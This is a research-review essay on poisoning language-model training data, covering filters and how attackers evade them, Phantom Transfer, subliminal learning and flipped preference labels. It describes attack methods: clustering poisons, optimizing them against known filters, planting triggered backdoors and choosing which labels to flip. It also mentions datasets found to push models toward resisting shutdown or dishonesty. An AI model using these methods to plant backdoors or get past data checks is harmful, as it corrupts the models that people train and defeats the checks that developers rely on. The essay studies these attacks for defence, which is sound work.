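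The weakness in this argument is that a filter, like a human reader, may catch nearly all the poisons from a given attack, or nearly none. In Draganov's control tests, every detection rate on the attacks was either 100% or 0%. A filter that catches 99% of the poisons from known attacks might catch none from a new one, in which case the attacker doesn't need to send extra poisons.

### Natural patterns that look like backdoors

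A general poison filter may also be impossible for a more basic reason. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data.

They illustrate this with image classifiers. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained classifier then leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat worked as a trigger, but a cat could plausibly wear a hat in a real picture, so it is hard to say why a filter should reject one. In another experiment, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary classifier answer "tennis ball". They write that this would count as a backdoor by most definitions, though no attacker had touched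 the data.

Every filter relies on some assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Khaddaj and colleagues point to attacks that get past embedding filters by making the network represent poisons and clean examples similarly. A filter designed to find small triggers will miss a larger one, such as a hat. One leading method assumes that poisons don't improve the model's accuracy on clean data, but some clean-label poisons do.

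Without trying to find the poisons, a developer can combine many models so that a limited number of changed examples provably cannot alter the result. Khaddaj and colleagues object that many useful features also occur in only a few examples. In practice, accuracy suffers when the method has to guarantee safety against more than a small number of poisons.

They propose assuming instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. To measure strength, they ask how well a model does on examples with a given feature after training on exactly *k* other examples that have it. If the average score is *g*(*k*), the feature's strength is

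*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

or the effect of one more such example. A backdoor that works with few poisons has to be strong in this sense. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use that as a trigger instead, so a defender would have no reason to worry about the weaker one first.

To illustrate the measure, Khaddaj and colleagues added a small red square to 1% of the images in a standard dataset of small images, then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the dataset. Nobody could afford to train a large language model that many times. An approximation that needs less computation worked against a range of standard attacks on image classifiers.

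Fine-tuning data also contains many strong features that its owner wants. A hundred examples that teach a model to reply in a table when asked for one could easily form a feature as strong as a backdoor. The method would then produce a list of strong features, and a person would have to decide which ones the owner wants.

A company with a small dataset may be able to tell backdoors from natural features. The argument that the two look alike applies to someone who knows nothing about the data, and the company knows quite a lot. It chose the tasks, and it has some idea of how often its customers mention a given brand. The developer of a web corpus knows much less about what to expect in the data.

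As with the 200 answers about Norvane, the company can also correct an unwanted feature without knowing whether an attacker planted it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) is about a different attacker: a dishonest trainer, or someone who tampers with the random numbers used in training. This attacker plants a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use. The result matters to a company that buys a finished model or pays someone else to do its fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether a company that trains its own model can find poisons in the data.

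### Attackers who know the filter

Koh and colleagues found that older attacks failed against their five filters, then designed new attacks to evade them. The filters used several of the ideas described above, including high loss, distance from the average example and distance from the nearest neighbours. With the filters in place and 3% of the data poisoned, the new attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%.

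The attacks use two main ideas. One is to put the poisons close together. A filter that flags isolated examples will miss a poison that has several others next to it, even if the whole group is far from the clean data. The other is to treat the filter's rules as constraints and search for the most damaging poisons that satisfy them. To get past a loss filter, for instance, the attacker picks the faulty model they want the defender to end up with, then chooses poisons that this model gets right, so the poisons have a low loss once the attack succeeds.

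These results come from simple linear classifiers with two possible answers. The attacks aimed to raise the overall error rate, whereas a backdoor attacker wants the model to seem to work normally. The poison share was also high, equivalent to 1,500 of the company's examples. Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean data, the test data and full knowledge of the training procedure, and they acknowledge that real attackers might have less. They also note that some of the poisons might still look odd to a human expert.

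Placing poisons close together can also make them easier to remove. In some cases, Koh and colleagues needed only two distinct poisons, repeated many times. A developer who removes duplicates would delete most of the copies. To avoid this in text, the attacker would have to reword each copy, which makes it harder to keep them all close together.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep their filters secret, so that attackers can't adjust their poisons until they pass. They also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters between teams in case an employee is the attacker, though they admit that this slows work and could make the filters worse. Koh and colleagues take the more cautious view that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works.

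Secrecy would protect some of the company's filters much better than others. Anyone can test their own poisons against a public perplexity filter or a commercial judge before submitting them, but an outside contributor can't compare them with the company's other 49,900 examples without having seen those examples.

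## Poisons whose content no reader can see

Checking the content of the examples is little help against encoded poisons, whose effect lies in a hidden pattern. The crudest are written in a cipher. In subtler attacks, every example is readable and ordinary, and the model learns the unwanted behaviour from the dataset as a whole.

### Ciphers and codes

A reviewer cannot read an enciphered example, but can see at once that it isn't normal text and ask the supplier why the instructions contain gibberish. A perplexity filter should flag the example too. Draganov and colleagues suggest that attacks with such conspicuous content have given people the impression that filtering datasets is enough.

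A code can also use ordinary words, so that harmless variations in an answer stand for something else. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two attacks of this kind that Davies and colleagues published in 2025, and mixed 1,035 encoded examples with 1,035 ordinary ones. A GPT-5 judge removed every encoded example and kept every ordinary one, but it had the codebook and a description of the attack, which a real dataset owner would not have.

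### Conclusions from harmless facts

Sometimes a model learns a behaviour that isn't stated in any training example. Clarke's models, for example, learned to write like someone from the 19th century after training on obsolete bird names. Betley and colleagues had already reported this effect of bird names in December 2025, along with the Hitler dataset that Draganov and colleagues used to test their filters. One proposed explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would give such answers and then responds as that character everywhere.

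This can happen without an attacker. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a dataset about business skills, which turned out after release to have made the model less honest.

Ye and colleagues searched automatically for sets of about 150 instruction examples that look ordinary but push a model towards one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. They found 6,575 such sets. One set contained everyday questions with nothing distressing in them, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

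They then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of these datasets and choose, from the list of eight, the behaviour each one caused. Four failed an attention check. Of the other 21 researchers' guesses, 63% named a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several of the eight. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21%, against 12.5% for random guessing. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86% on the first measure and 57% on the second.

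The test was easier than a reviewer's job in one respect, because the participating researchers knew that every dataset had a side effect and could choose it from a list. But they spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset and usually looked at 10 of its 150 examples. More time might have helped, but a reviewer who sees nothing odd has no reason to keep looking. The researchers did worst on the most natural-looking datasets, where they beat chance by only 7 percentage points.

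The side effects were often small, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained a model on the same data again. Those that were harder to predict also appeared less often in other models, which makes them weaker evidence of a general danger. Of the datasets that all three of the study's automated readers got right, 84% had the same effect on five other models, compared with 53% of those that all three got wrong.

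### Subliminal learning

Training data can also pass on a preference without containing any facts related to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the preference and trained a "student" copy of the same model on the numbers. The student then tended to name owls as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning and found that it also worked with code and written-out reasoning.

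The student learned from the numbers only how to imitate the teacher's choice of them, but the change to its weights that improved the imitation also strengthened its preference for owls. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem of Cloud's that makes this less surprising. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

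The theorem requires the two models to share a starting point. In a different model, the weights that affect number choices may have no connection to those that affect opinions about owls. The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, almost nothing transferred.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different preferences would have produced different tokens. If the student isn't trained on those tokens, the effect largely disappears. But to find them, a dataset's owner needs to compare the teacher with others that have different preferences, and an attacker is unlikely to provide those.

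Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried to find the responsible data by attribution instead. In one small Qwen model, the top-ranked 10% of tokens were enough to produce the whole preference for dogs. Ranking whole examples worked less well, probably because the important tokens are scattered over many examples. On an OLMo model, ranking whole examples was hardly better than chance for two of the three animals.

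Published demonstrations of subliminal learning usually take tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines the reason in a simplified setting, where the trait is a single known vector added to the teacher's activations (the numbers a model computes internally while processing text). The student tries to recover this vector from the number sequences the teacher writes. Some directions of the vector strongly affect which numbers the teacher writes, and others barely do.

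Let λ be the strength of that effect for one direction, and *N* the number of tokens in the training data. Each token is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, which adds noise of about √(λ/*N*) to the training signal. To recover the direction, training has in effect to divide the signal by λ, which turns the noise into

√(λ/*N*) / λ = 1/√(λ*N*)

A direction that affects the numbers a hundredth as strongly therefore takes about a hundred times as many tokens to recover equally well. Chen and colleagues eliminated this noise by giving the student the teacher's full probabilities for each token, and a few hundred examples were then enough to recover the vector almost exactly. An attacker who can only submit text has to submit enough of it to overcome the noise. A developer who distils a model from a teacher's probabilities, as NVIDIA does, would lose the protection the noise provides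 if the teacher had an unwanted trait and the student shared its starting weights.

### Phantom Transfer

A company could avoid most subliminal learning by taking its data from a different model family, and few companies train on lists of random numbers. Phantom Transfer works across model families and uses answers to everyday instructions. Draganov's teacher model was instructed to love a target and wrote short answers. The answers left after removing those that hint at the target are bland. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, one pro-UK teacher wrote "A software intermediary."

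The main experiments had four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. The teachers were Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the students were the same two models plus GPT-4.1 Mini and OLMo 2. The attack worked in nearly every combination, while students trained on clean data almost never named the target. GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher for Stalin, possibly because it did not adopt the pro-Stalin persona.

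In tests on three more student models, between 6% and 96% of answers named the target, depending on the model and the target. The attack also worked to some extent for many of the 30 public figures tested, but Draganov and colleagues could not reliably predict which ones, so an attacker might have to try several times.

Filters caught few of the poisons. The word-frequency filter flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of them, or 4.3% to 5.4% when it had a clean version of the same dataset for comparison. The language-model judge flagged at most 1.2%, or 5.8% when it was given the target and the exact details of the attack. Without the extra information, the word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of clean answers and the judge flagged 7.8%, so the judge flagged poisons less often than clean answers.

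These figures somewhat exaggerate how hard the poisons are to detect. When making the dataset, Draganov and colleagues ran a judge based on the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, over every answer three times and removed anything it flagged as suspicious. When they later used that model as a defence, the remaining poisons were ones it had already missed. A different or stronger judge might do better.

The results of training on the filtered data are more convincing. If the poison were only in a few leftover hints, removing them should stop the attack. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each defence. The first column is a baseline, for which Draganov and colleagues removed a tenth of the examples at random.

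| Target | Random removal | Judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Each rate comes from about 50 questions, so differences of about ten points may be chance. One defence, paraphrasing by another model, more than halved the rate for three of the four targets, although the rate for the United Kingdom rose. It was less effective for the full-size GPT-4.1, which still named every target except Stalin 44% to 60% of the time.

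The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely. But even after training on poisons for the same four targets, it sorted only about 30% of examples correctly into five groups (clean data and the four targets), compared with 20% for guessing. Four filters based on embeddings stopped none of the attacks.

Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoor in this way. For half of a dataset of 50,000 examples, a model told to love Reagan reworded the instructions and a model told to love Catholicism wrote the answers. Open references to both were removed. The trained models mentioned Catholicism more often when a user mentioned Reagan, so they had learned both the trigger and the behaviour. Searching the dataset for a suspicious trigger phrase would therefore find nothing. Mentioning the United States also set off the backdoor to some extent, and the reverse version, with Catholicism as the trigger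 and Reagan as the target, worked much worse.

### Few examples or a large share

Phantom Transfer's success depends on the share of poisoned examples. To reach the 40% that worked in the diluted tests, an attacker would have to supply 20,000 of the company's 50,000 examples. Nobody seems to have shown that the attack works at a share close to the 0.2% in the company's case.

The number of poisons can still be small if they make up the whole dataset. Ye and colleagues used a version of Phantom Transfer as one of their search methods, and it produced working datasets of about 150 examples, especially for preferences. When they dropped the requirement for short answers, which Draganov and colleagues list as a limitation, they still got datasets that worked and looked natural. Short answers may therefore not be essential, but clean data mixed in with the poisons remains a problem for the attacker.

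Behaviour inferred from facts seems to tolerate more dilution, at least when it has a trigger. Clarke's 600 bird-name poisons worked when they made up about 3% of the data. That is still well above the company's 0.2%, though 600 examples are much easier to slip into a dataset than 20,000.

Encoded poisons are cheap to produce because a model writes them. Draganov and colleagues spent several thousand dollars on their whole study, which included dozens of training runs. The hard part is getting control of the model that writes most of a dataset's answers. If an attacker managed that, reading the data would be unlikely to reveal the tampering.

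The poisons looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, who did not formally test human reviewers. The study by Ye and colleagues is the closest substitute, and it suggests that people would do poorly at spotting such poisons. The company's main protection against encoded poisons is therefore the large share of the dataset they seem to need, rather than anyone's ability to recognise them.

### What carries the signal

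Nobody knows exactly what the poison in Phantom Transfer is. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) write in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* that they cannot point to the poison in the data even when they know the target. Leftover hints are probably not the whole explanation, because the attack still worked after the informed judge had removed examples containing them. Readers of their earlier work had suspected such hints because the first pro-Stalin dataset was full of phrases about "forging ahead".

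They suggest that different models learn similar associations from similar pretraining text. People who admire Britain may favour certain words, subjects and phrases, and a model told to admire Britain would favour them too, even in answers that have nothing to do with Britain. Another model could then learn the preference for Britain from the style. This fits the attack's success across model families and the finding that open-ended instructions, which leave more room for style, make stronger poisons. The signal would then be in the language itself, and any good model could in principle detect it. Paraphrasing should weaken the signal without removing it, which is roughly what happened.

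Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more mathematical account. Let *s* be a system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model how to behave, and let *p* and *r* be an ordinary prompt and response. They find that approximately

log P(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ ψ(*p*, *r*) · φ(*s*)

Here ψ turns a training example into a list of numbers, φ does the same for the system prompt, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training on almost any example makes a given behaviour very slightly more or less likely, even if the example's meaning is unrelated to the behaviour. Someone who selects thousands of examples that all make the behaviour more likely can produce it without writing any text. In one demonstration, a model learned to answer in Spanish from a selection from a preference dataset that contained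 no Spanish.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary example pushes a model towards or away from a behaviour by a random amount of about 1, and that a poison pushes it 0.05 further towards the behaviour on average. No reviewer could recognise a single poison by a difference that small. But 10,000 poisons add up to an extra push of 500, while the random pushes of 10,000 examples add up to only about 100 in either direction. In the company's dataset, 100 poisons would add a push of 5, against random variation of over 200.

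If this picture is right, a hundred examples are too few to have much effect when the signal in each is faint enough to go unnoticed. This suggests that owners should test the dataset as a whole, for instance by comparing a supplier's selection with the larger collection it came from. The calculation does not apply to triggered backdoors, which clean data barely counteracts.

Steering vectors provide another explanation, at least for the original number experiments. A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to the model's activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling a teacher model to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and that a student trained on the teacher's number sequences acquires a similar vector. When they cancelled the vector in the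 teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Cancelling it in a trained student removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much but not all of the effect.

The same vector means different things in different models, which would explain why subliminal learning needs a shared starting model. But for the same reason, this account can't easily explain Phantom Transfer. Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce their attack by steering a small Gemma 3 model. In most cases, the students named the target or something closely related less than 20% of the time, even though the steered text openly praised it. The students were a larger Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, neither of which shared the teacher's weights, so the result doesn't contradict Blank's findings. It is still puzzling that open praise had less effect than bland answers.

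Blank and colleagues found that the preference passed on only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute, and not when they trained all the weights. The LessWrong post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right …* disputes this and reports that fuller training needs more distinct examples to pass the preference on. A company should therefore not rely on full fine-tuning as a defence.

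If a vector is responsible, the clearest evidence will be inside the trained model. Egan and colleagues fine-tuned one model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and looked for a weight change that was nearly the same each time. They recovered animal preferences without knowing what to look for. The method requires several varied datasets from one source, and the owner has to train on them first.

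The best evidence that an owner can detect such signals before training comes from Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. In most of these experiments, a system prompt gave the teacher its preference. Hu and colleagues show that this hidden prompt should, in theory, fit the data better than any other. Given instructions *x*ᵢ and answers *y*ᵢ, they look for the prompt *s* that makes the average of

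−log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *s*)

as small as possible. Their method, called SALVE, first finds a list of numbers that does the job of a prompt, then has the model put it into words, keeping the sentences that best fit the data. In 20 runs on number sequences from teachers that loved an animal, it produced a prompt naming the right animal 18 times. Most standard methods of searching for prompts never did.

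SALVE also worked on some selected preference data of the kind Aden-Ali and colleagues study, where it found prompts describing flattery or malice. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector rather than a prompt. When Hu and colleagues diluted the number sequences with clean ones, SALVE could still identify the animal in the cases that matter most to an owner, where the data noticeably affected a student.

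Their main experiments don't include Phantom Transfer, and all the datasets they tested had a planted signal. A single prompt can describe only the strongest patterns in a dataset. A prompt for the company's 50,000 examples would probably describe the tasks and tone the company wants, and a trigger that appears in 100 of those examples might not affect the prompt at all.

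## Contractors, volunteers and preference labels

A company that cannot recognise a poisoned example by reading it can still check who supplied it. Premise 5 is that the owner of a curated dataset can trust its suppliers or trace a bad example back to one of them. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on how many people have access to the data and what each of them can change. Preference labels are a particular worry because a supplier can flip one without writing any text that a reader could object to.

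### Who can reach the data

Almost anyone can reach pretraining data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimated in 2023 that $60 would have bought enough expired domain names to control 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. But someone who poisons the web can't control whether the poison gets through a developer's filters or has the intended effect.

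Curated data is harder for attackers to reach. Banerjee and Aarne argue that most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker needs inside access, except at companies that train models on user feedback. There, users could coax a model into bad answers and then give them a "thumbs up". They also think insiders may succeed more often than outsiders, because an insider can study the company's filters first.

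"Inside access" covers people in very different positions, though, and most of them can't study any filters.

| Who | What they can change | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page | Pretraining text | Filters and chance |
| Volunteer | Examples in an open dataset | Public review, if anyone does it |
| User of a chatbot | Their own prompts and ratings | The company decides what to train on |
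| Contractor who writes examples | Instructions and answers | Hiring checks and review of their work |
| Contractor who compares answers | Usually only the label | The same, plus other people's labels |
| Employee who handles training data | Potentially anything, including the filters | Access controls and the law |

The law may be a weaker obstacle than it looks. Banerjee and Aarne expect US prosecutors to use computer-fraud law against an employee who sabotages a model without a foreign government's help. As far as they know, no court has tested that law on someone who had permission to use the systems.

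How the company divides the work also affects how hard the attack is. Suppose the company buys 50,000 preference labels, and an attacker wants to flip 100 of them. If 20 contractors supply 2,500 labels each, one dishonest contractor has to flip only 4% of their own work. If 100 contractors supply 500 each, that contractor has to flip 20%, which is easier to notice. If 10,000 people supply five each, the attacker has to recruit at least 20 of them. A small dataset with few suppliers gives each supplier more influence, although the company can get to know them better.

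With so little research on how easily an attacker could become a contractor, the best evidence is journalism about the companies that hire contractors.

### The labelling industry in 2026

The work has moved from simple labelling towards expert judgement. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025), the data company Scale AI first used many contractors to label text and images, then gradually brought in better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. OpenAI increasingly turned to newer suppliers such as Mercor, which recruits experts to help train models.

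In July 2026, Mercor was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value nine months earlier (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also wants Chinese AI developers as clients. A few suppliers therefore serve many of the leading laboratories, so someone who compromised one might reach several models.

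*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, gives the clearest description of the work. OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors on Project Lily to read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several possible replies. The contractors see the user's prompt only after choosing a task from a dashboard, so it would be hard for them to seek out conversations on a particular subject. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

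Some contractors supply much more than ratings. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays a Wired report that OpenAI and a supplier, Handshake AI, asked contractors for real files from their past or present jobs, such as spreadsheets and code repositories. They also asked for the request that had led to each file. Such a contractor controls both the instruction and the answer, and a reviewer has little to compare a private company's spreadsheet with. The example might also be long, and a code repository has many places to hide a flaw.

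Suppliers have had security failures as well. Dina reports that Mercor lost its business with Meta because of a data breach in the spring of 2026. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish confidentiality from integrity. An intruder who copies a dataset has broken its confidentiality, but to poison it the intruder must also be able to change it without anyone noticing. The report of the breach shows that a developer can be exposed through a supplier's computers, however carefully it guards its own, but it is not evidence that anyone altered training data.

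Suppliers could watch their workers more closely, but that has drawbacks too. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) covers accusations that Scale AI spied on the people who train AI models for it.

### Careless work and sabotage

Cox (September 2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI tools to do the work. According to an internal document, some projects had more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it.

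These contractors were cutting corners, and there is no sign that they wanted to change the model's behaviour. One told Cox that they had "just needed a little boost". Their shortcuts still matter for premise 5, because the dataset's records would list a person as the source of a chatbot's judgement. If that chatbot had an unwanted preference, the preference might pass into the data as Draganov and colleagues demonstrated, and the owner would not know which model to suspect.

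The dismissals also show what suppliers check for. Some contractors review others' work, under instructions to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. The instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable, and reviewers must not explain their suspicions, since that would help people avoid detection. These rules are sensible for catching shortcuts, but a saboteur who worked slowly and wrote every comment by hand would show none of these signs.

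Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and described real sabotage. The contractor said they either chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The account is anonymous, and Cox does not identify the models or report any measured effect. If the account is true, a contractor has deliberately poisoned preference data. But the aim was general damage, and none of this reporting describes a contractor planting a backdoor or teaching a model to favour someone's product.

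The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. That seems right for this kind of sabotage. If one of 300 equally busy contractors always picks the worse of two answers, about 0.3% of the labels are wrong. A contractor who chooses at random gets half as many wrong, so deliberate sabotage does only about twice as much general damage as rating answers without reading them. An attacker with a specific goal can do much more with the same number of labels.

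### Why a flipped label looks like a disagreement

Suppose a user asks which kettle to buy. One answer recommends a Norvane, the fictional brand from the earlier example, and the other recommends a rival. Both are accurate and polite, so a reviewer couldn't call it an error if a contractor marked either one as better. A contractor who favours Norvane every time is therefore poisoning the preference data with labels that each look legitimate, as in a clean-label attack.

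Annotators' instructions leave plenty of room for this. One guide that Cox saw specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and two honest people can easily disagree about how warm is appropriate.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels do not record a preference. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot that depends on the question's wording. The problem is smaller when one answer is clearly better, but it is worse for judgements about harm, political balance or emotional support, which matter a good deal to developers trying to make a model safe.

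Honest disagreement is common enough to hide a small attack. For HH-RLHF, Wu cites about 63% agreement between researchers and annotators, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose the company hires an honest auditor, who agrees with honest labels at that rate, to relabel all 50,000 pairs. If no labels were flipped, the auditor should disagree with about 18,500 of them. If someone flipped 100 typical labels, the expected number rises to 18,526. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 108 in either direction, so the company couldn't detect the extra 26 from the total.

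Sorting the disagreements by contractor makes a dishonest one easier to spot. If 100 contractors each supply 500 labels, the auditor should disagree with about 185 labels from an honest contractor and 211 from one who flipped 100. Those 26 extra disagreements amount to 2.4 standard deviations, but about one of the 99 honest contractors would show an equally large excess by chance. The company could find out which of the two flipped labels by having more people relabel their work. If the dishonest contractor had supplied 2,500 labels instead, the same 26 extra disagreements would be only about one standard deviation.

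An average of 63% also mixes easy pairs with hard ones. Most readers would object to a label that prefers bomb-making instructions to a refusal, so an attacker who flips such labels is using dirty-label poisons and risks discovery. When the choice between two responses is close, an auditor learns almost nothing from a single label.

### Wu's swapped choices

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead.

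Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The page then showed the rejected answer instead, which said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

People who did not report a swap had not necessarily forgotten their choice. For 69 of the swaps, their reasons matched the answer they had originally picked, even though the other one was on the screen. For 42, the reasons matched the answer on the screen, and for 71 they were too vague to match either. Some participants may have half-noticed a mistake and carried on. Either way, an unreported swap stays in the dataset.

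The experiment is most relevant to an attacker who can change labels after annotators submit them but before they reach the dataset, such as an intruder in a supplier's systems. Asking annotators to confirm their labels would probably catch few changes if the confirmation page looked like Wu's, which showed only one answer. Professional tools often keep both answers in view, and Wu accepts that the share of changes caught could differ with those tools. The participants were also online crowdworkers rather than specialists.

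The 91% is weak evidence of how an independent auditor would do. Wu's participants had no reason to suspect tampering, whereas an auditor would know that some labels might be false. An auditor would also see both answers and the label, and would have made no earlier choice. Wu's participants were also honest, so the experiment does not measure how well anyone can spot a saboteur. The auditor's main obstacle is the ordinary disagreement described above. Wu's participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that the 63% used in the calculation may be optimistic for ordinary crowdworkers.

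### How many random flips a reward model tolerates

Wu also trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF after swapping a random share of its 160,800 training labels. Wu measured accuracy as how often a model scored the preferred answer higher on untouched test pairs. Wu also measured the average gap between the two scores, which shows how strong a signal the model gives to later training.

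The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, but by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. Halving the gap between the scores required swapping about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. These swaps were added to the 10–15% of labels that Wu estimates were already wrong. For the company, 100 random flips in 50,000 labels would be negligible compared with the errors already there.

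Accuracy is a poor way to detect corruption, though. At 10% corruption, the smaller model switched which answer it rated higher on 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy barely changed because, on these figures, roughly 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these switches would happen between any two training runs.

Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. A model trained with half of its labels swapped, which is the same as having no labels, picked no better than chance. Yet the scores it gave its picks rose steadily as the number of answers grew. A developer watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

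Wu used a better test, which compared five models trained on the suspect data with five trained on clean data and could reliably detect 10% corruption. But a company rarely has a version of its dataset that it knows is clean, and Wu did not test corruption rates anywhere near 0.2%.

### Chosen flips

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip does more damage than one who flips them at random. In Wu's experiments, swapping the 30% of pairs hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the easiest 30% left most of it intact. Labels on close calls are also the ones auditors are least able to dispute. But 30% is a very large share, and the goal was again general damage.

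*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies an annotator who can set labels but cannot change the prompts or answers. It starts from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers, then calculates how many of those flips were unnecessary. A reward model represents each answer with a limited number of features. When there are many more answer pairs than features, different sets of flips can have the same effect on the reward model, so an attacker can use the smallest set.

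On a dataset of about 74,000 pairs, this reduced the number of flips needed by 8% to 13%, and the attack stayed nearly as effective. On HH-RLHF, which is twice the size, it reduced the number by 20% to 30%, but the attack also became weaker: one model's answers grew by 27% instead of 55%. On a dataset of 3,820 pairs, it made no reduction. Small datasets have less redundancy for an attacker to exploit, which is a modest point in their favour.

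Even after a 30% reduction, an attack that would have flipped 5% of the labels in HH-RLHF needs about 5,600 false ones. Kusaka and colleagues also assumed that the attacker has the whole labelled dataset, which fits an employee better than a contractor who sees only their own tasks.

A lower limit on the number of flips comes from Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They studied DPO in a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping one label then shifts the training signal by a fixed amount, which is at most 2β, where β is a DPO setting. To make training settle on a chosen target model, the flips have to cancel the combined pull of the clean labels away from it. If *G* is the size of that pull,

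number of flips ≥ *G* / (2β)

With β = 0.1, for example, each flip can cancel at most 0.2 of the clean labels' pull. If that pull totals 100, the attacker needs at least 500 flips, and may need many more if the available pairs don't push in the right direction. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no set of a given number of flips can reach the target, so in this simplified setting an owner could sometimes prove that a small attack is impossible.

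The formula helps explain when dataset size matters. If each extra clean pair works against the attacker's goal by a similar amount on average, doubling the dataset doubles *G* and the attacker needs twice as many flips, so the outcome depends on the share of labels flipped. Yang and colleagues mention earlier theoretical work with a similar result for attackers who add pairs instead of flipping labels. But for a triggered backdoor, extra clean pairs add little to *G*, so the number of flips needed hardly grows. Real language models are more complicated, because the effect of a flip changes as the model learns.

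In DPO experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, flipping 2% of the preference pairs was enough to make a backdoor trigger work every time in the smallest model. In Wu's experiments, randomly flipping 10% barely affected accuracy. The two studies used different training methods and measures, but the gap is large enough to show that tolerance for random errors doesn't predict the danger from errors an attacker chooses.

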